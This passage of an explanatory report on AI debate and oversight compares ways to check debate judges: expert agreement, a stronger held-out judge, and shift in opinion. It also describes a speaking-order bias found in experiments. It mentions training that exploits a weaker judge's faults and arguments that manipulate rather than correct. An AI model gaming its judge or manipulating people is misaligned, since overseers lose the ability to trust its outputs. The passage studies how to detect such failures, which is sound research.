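| Agreement with experts | Whether a model predicts what certain experts prefer | The experts may share a mistake, or values that other people do not hold |
| A stronger judge | Whether training exploits faults that the weaker judge misses | Both judges may fall for the same trick |
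| Shift in opinion | Whether an argument moves people, and how far | A correction and a manipulation can produce the same shift |

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge for fuzzy tasks. A developer would train small models with a small judge and use the judgments of a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers. They have not tried this yet. The rubric experiments described earlier used stronger judges in a similar way, and in some of them the stronger judge's scores fell while the training judge's kept rising, so the method can catch at least some failures. A natural first step would be to repeat the mathematics experiment with a stronger judge and check whether its scores start to fall when accuracy does.

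Success there would still not settle the question about the diary. A more capable judge, like the panel of child psychologists, might notice facts that Ruth missed, but it would have no more authority than she has to decide how much a daughter's privacy matters.

A shift in opinion looks like the weakest of the four, especially since the persuasion studies found that most of the shift can fade within months. It is more informative when combined with another check. For example, an overseer could tell judges afterwards which of a debater's claims were false and see how many return to their first answer. Judges who switch back were probably misled, but the overseer still cannot tell whether the new answer is better for those who keep it.

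Some faults can be detected without an answer key or a substitute for one. In the 2025 experiment on moral questions, Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which one model spoke second in every round and could reply to what it had just read. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings, even though each model argued both sides. Speaking order should not decide a debate, whatever the right answer is, and in their later experiment both debaters wrote their turns at the same time. Checking whether a verdict stays the same when the order changes is a useful test, but a judge that decided before the debate would also pass it.
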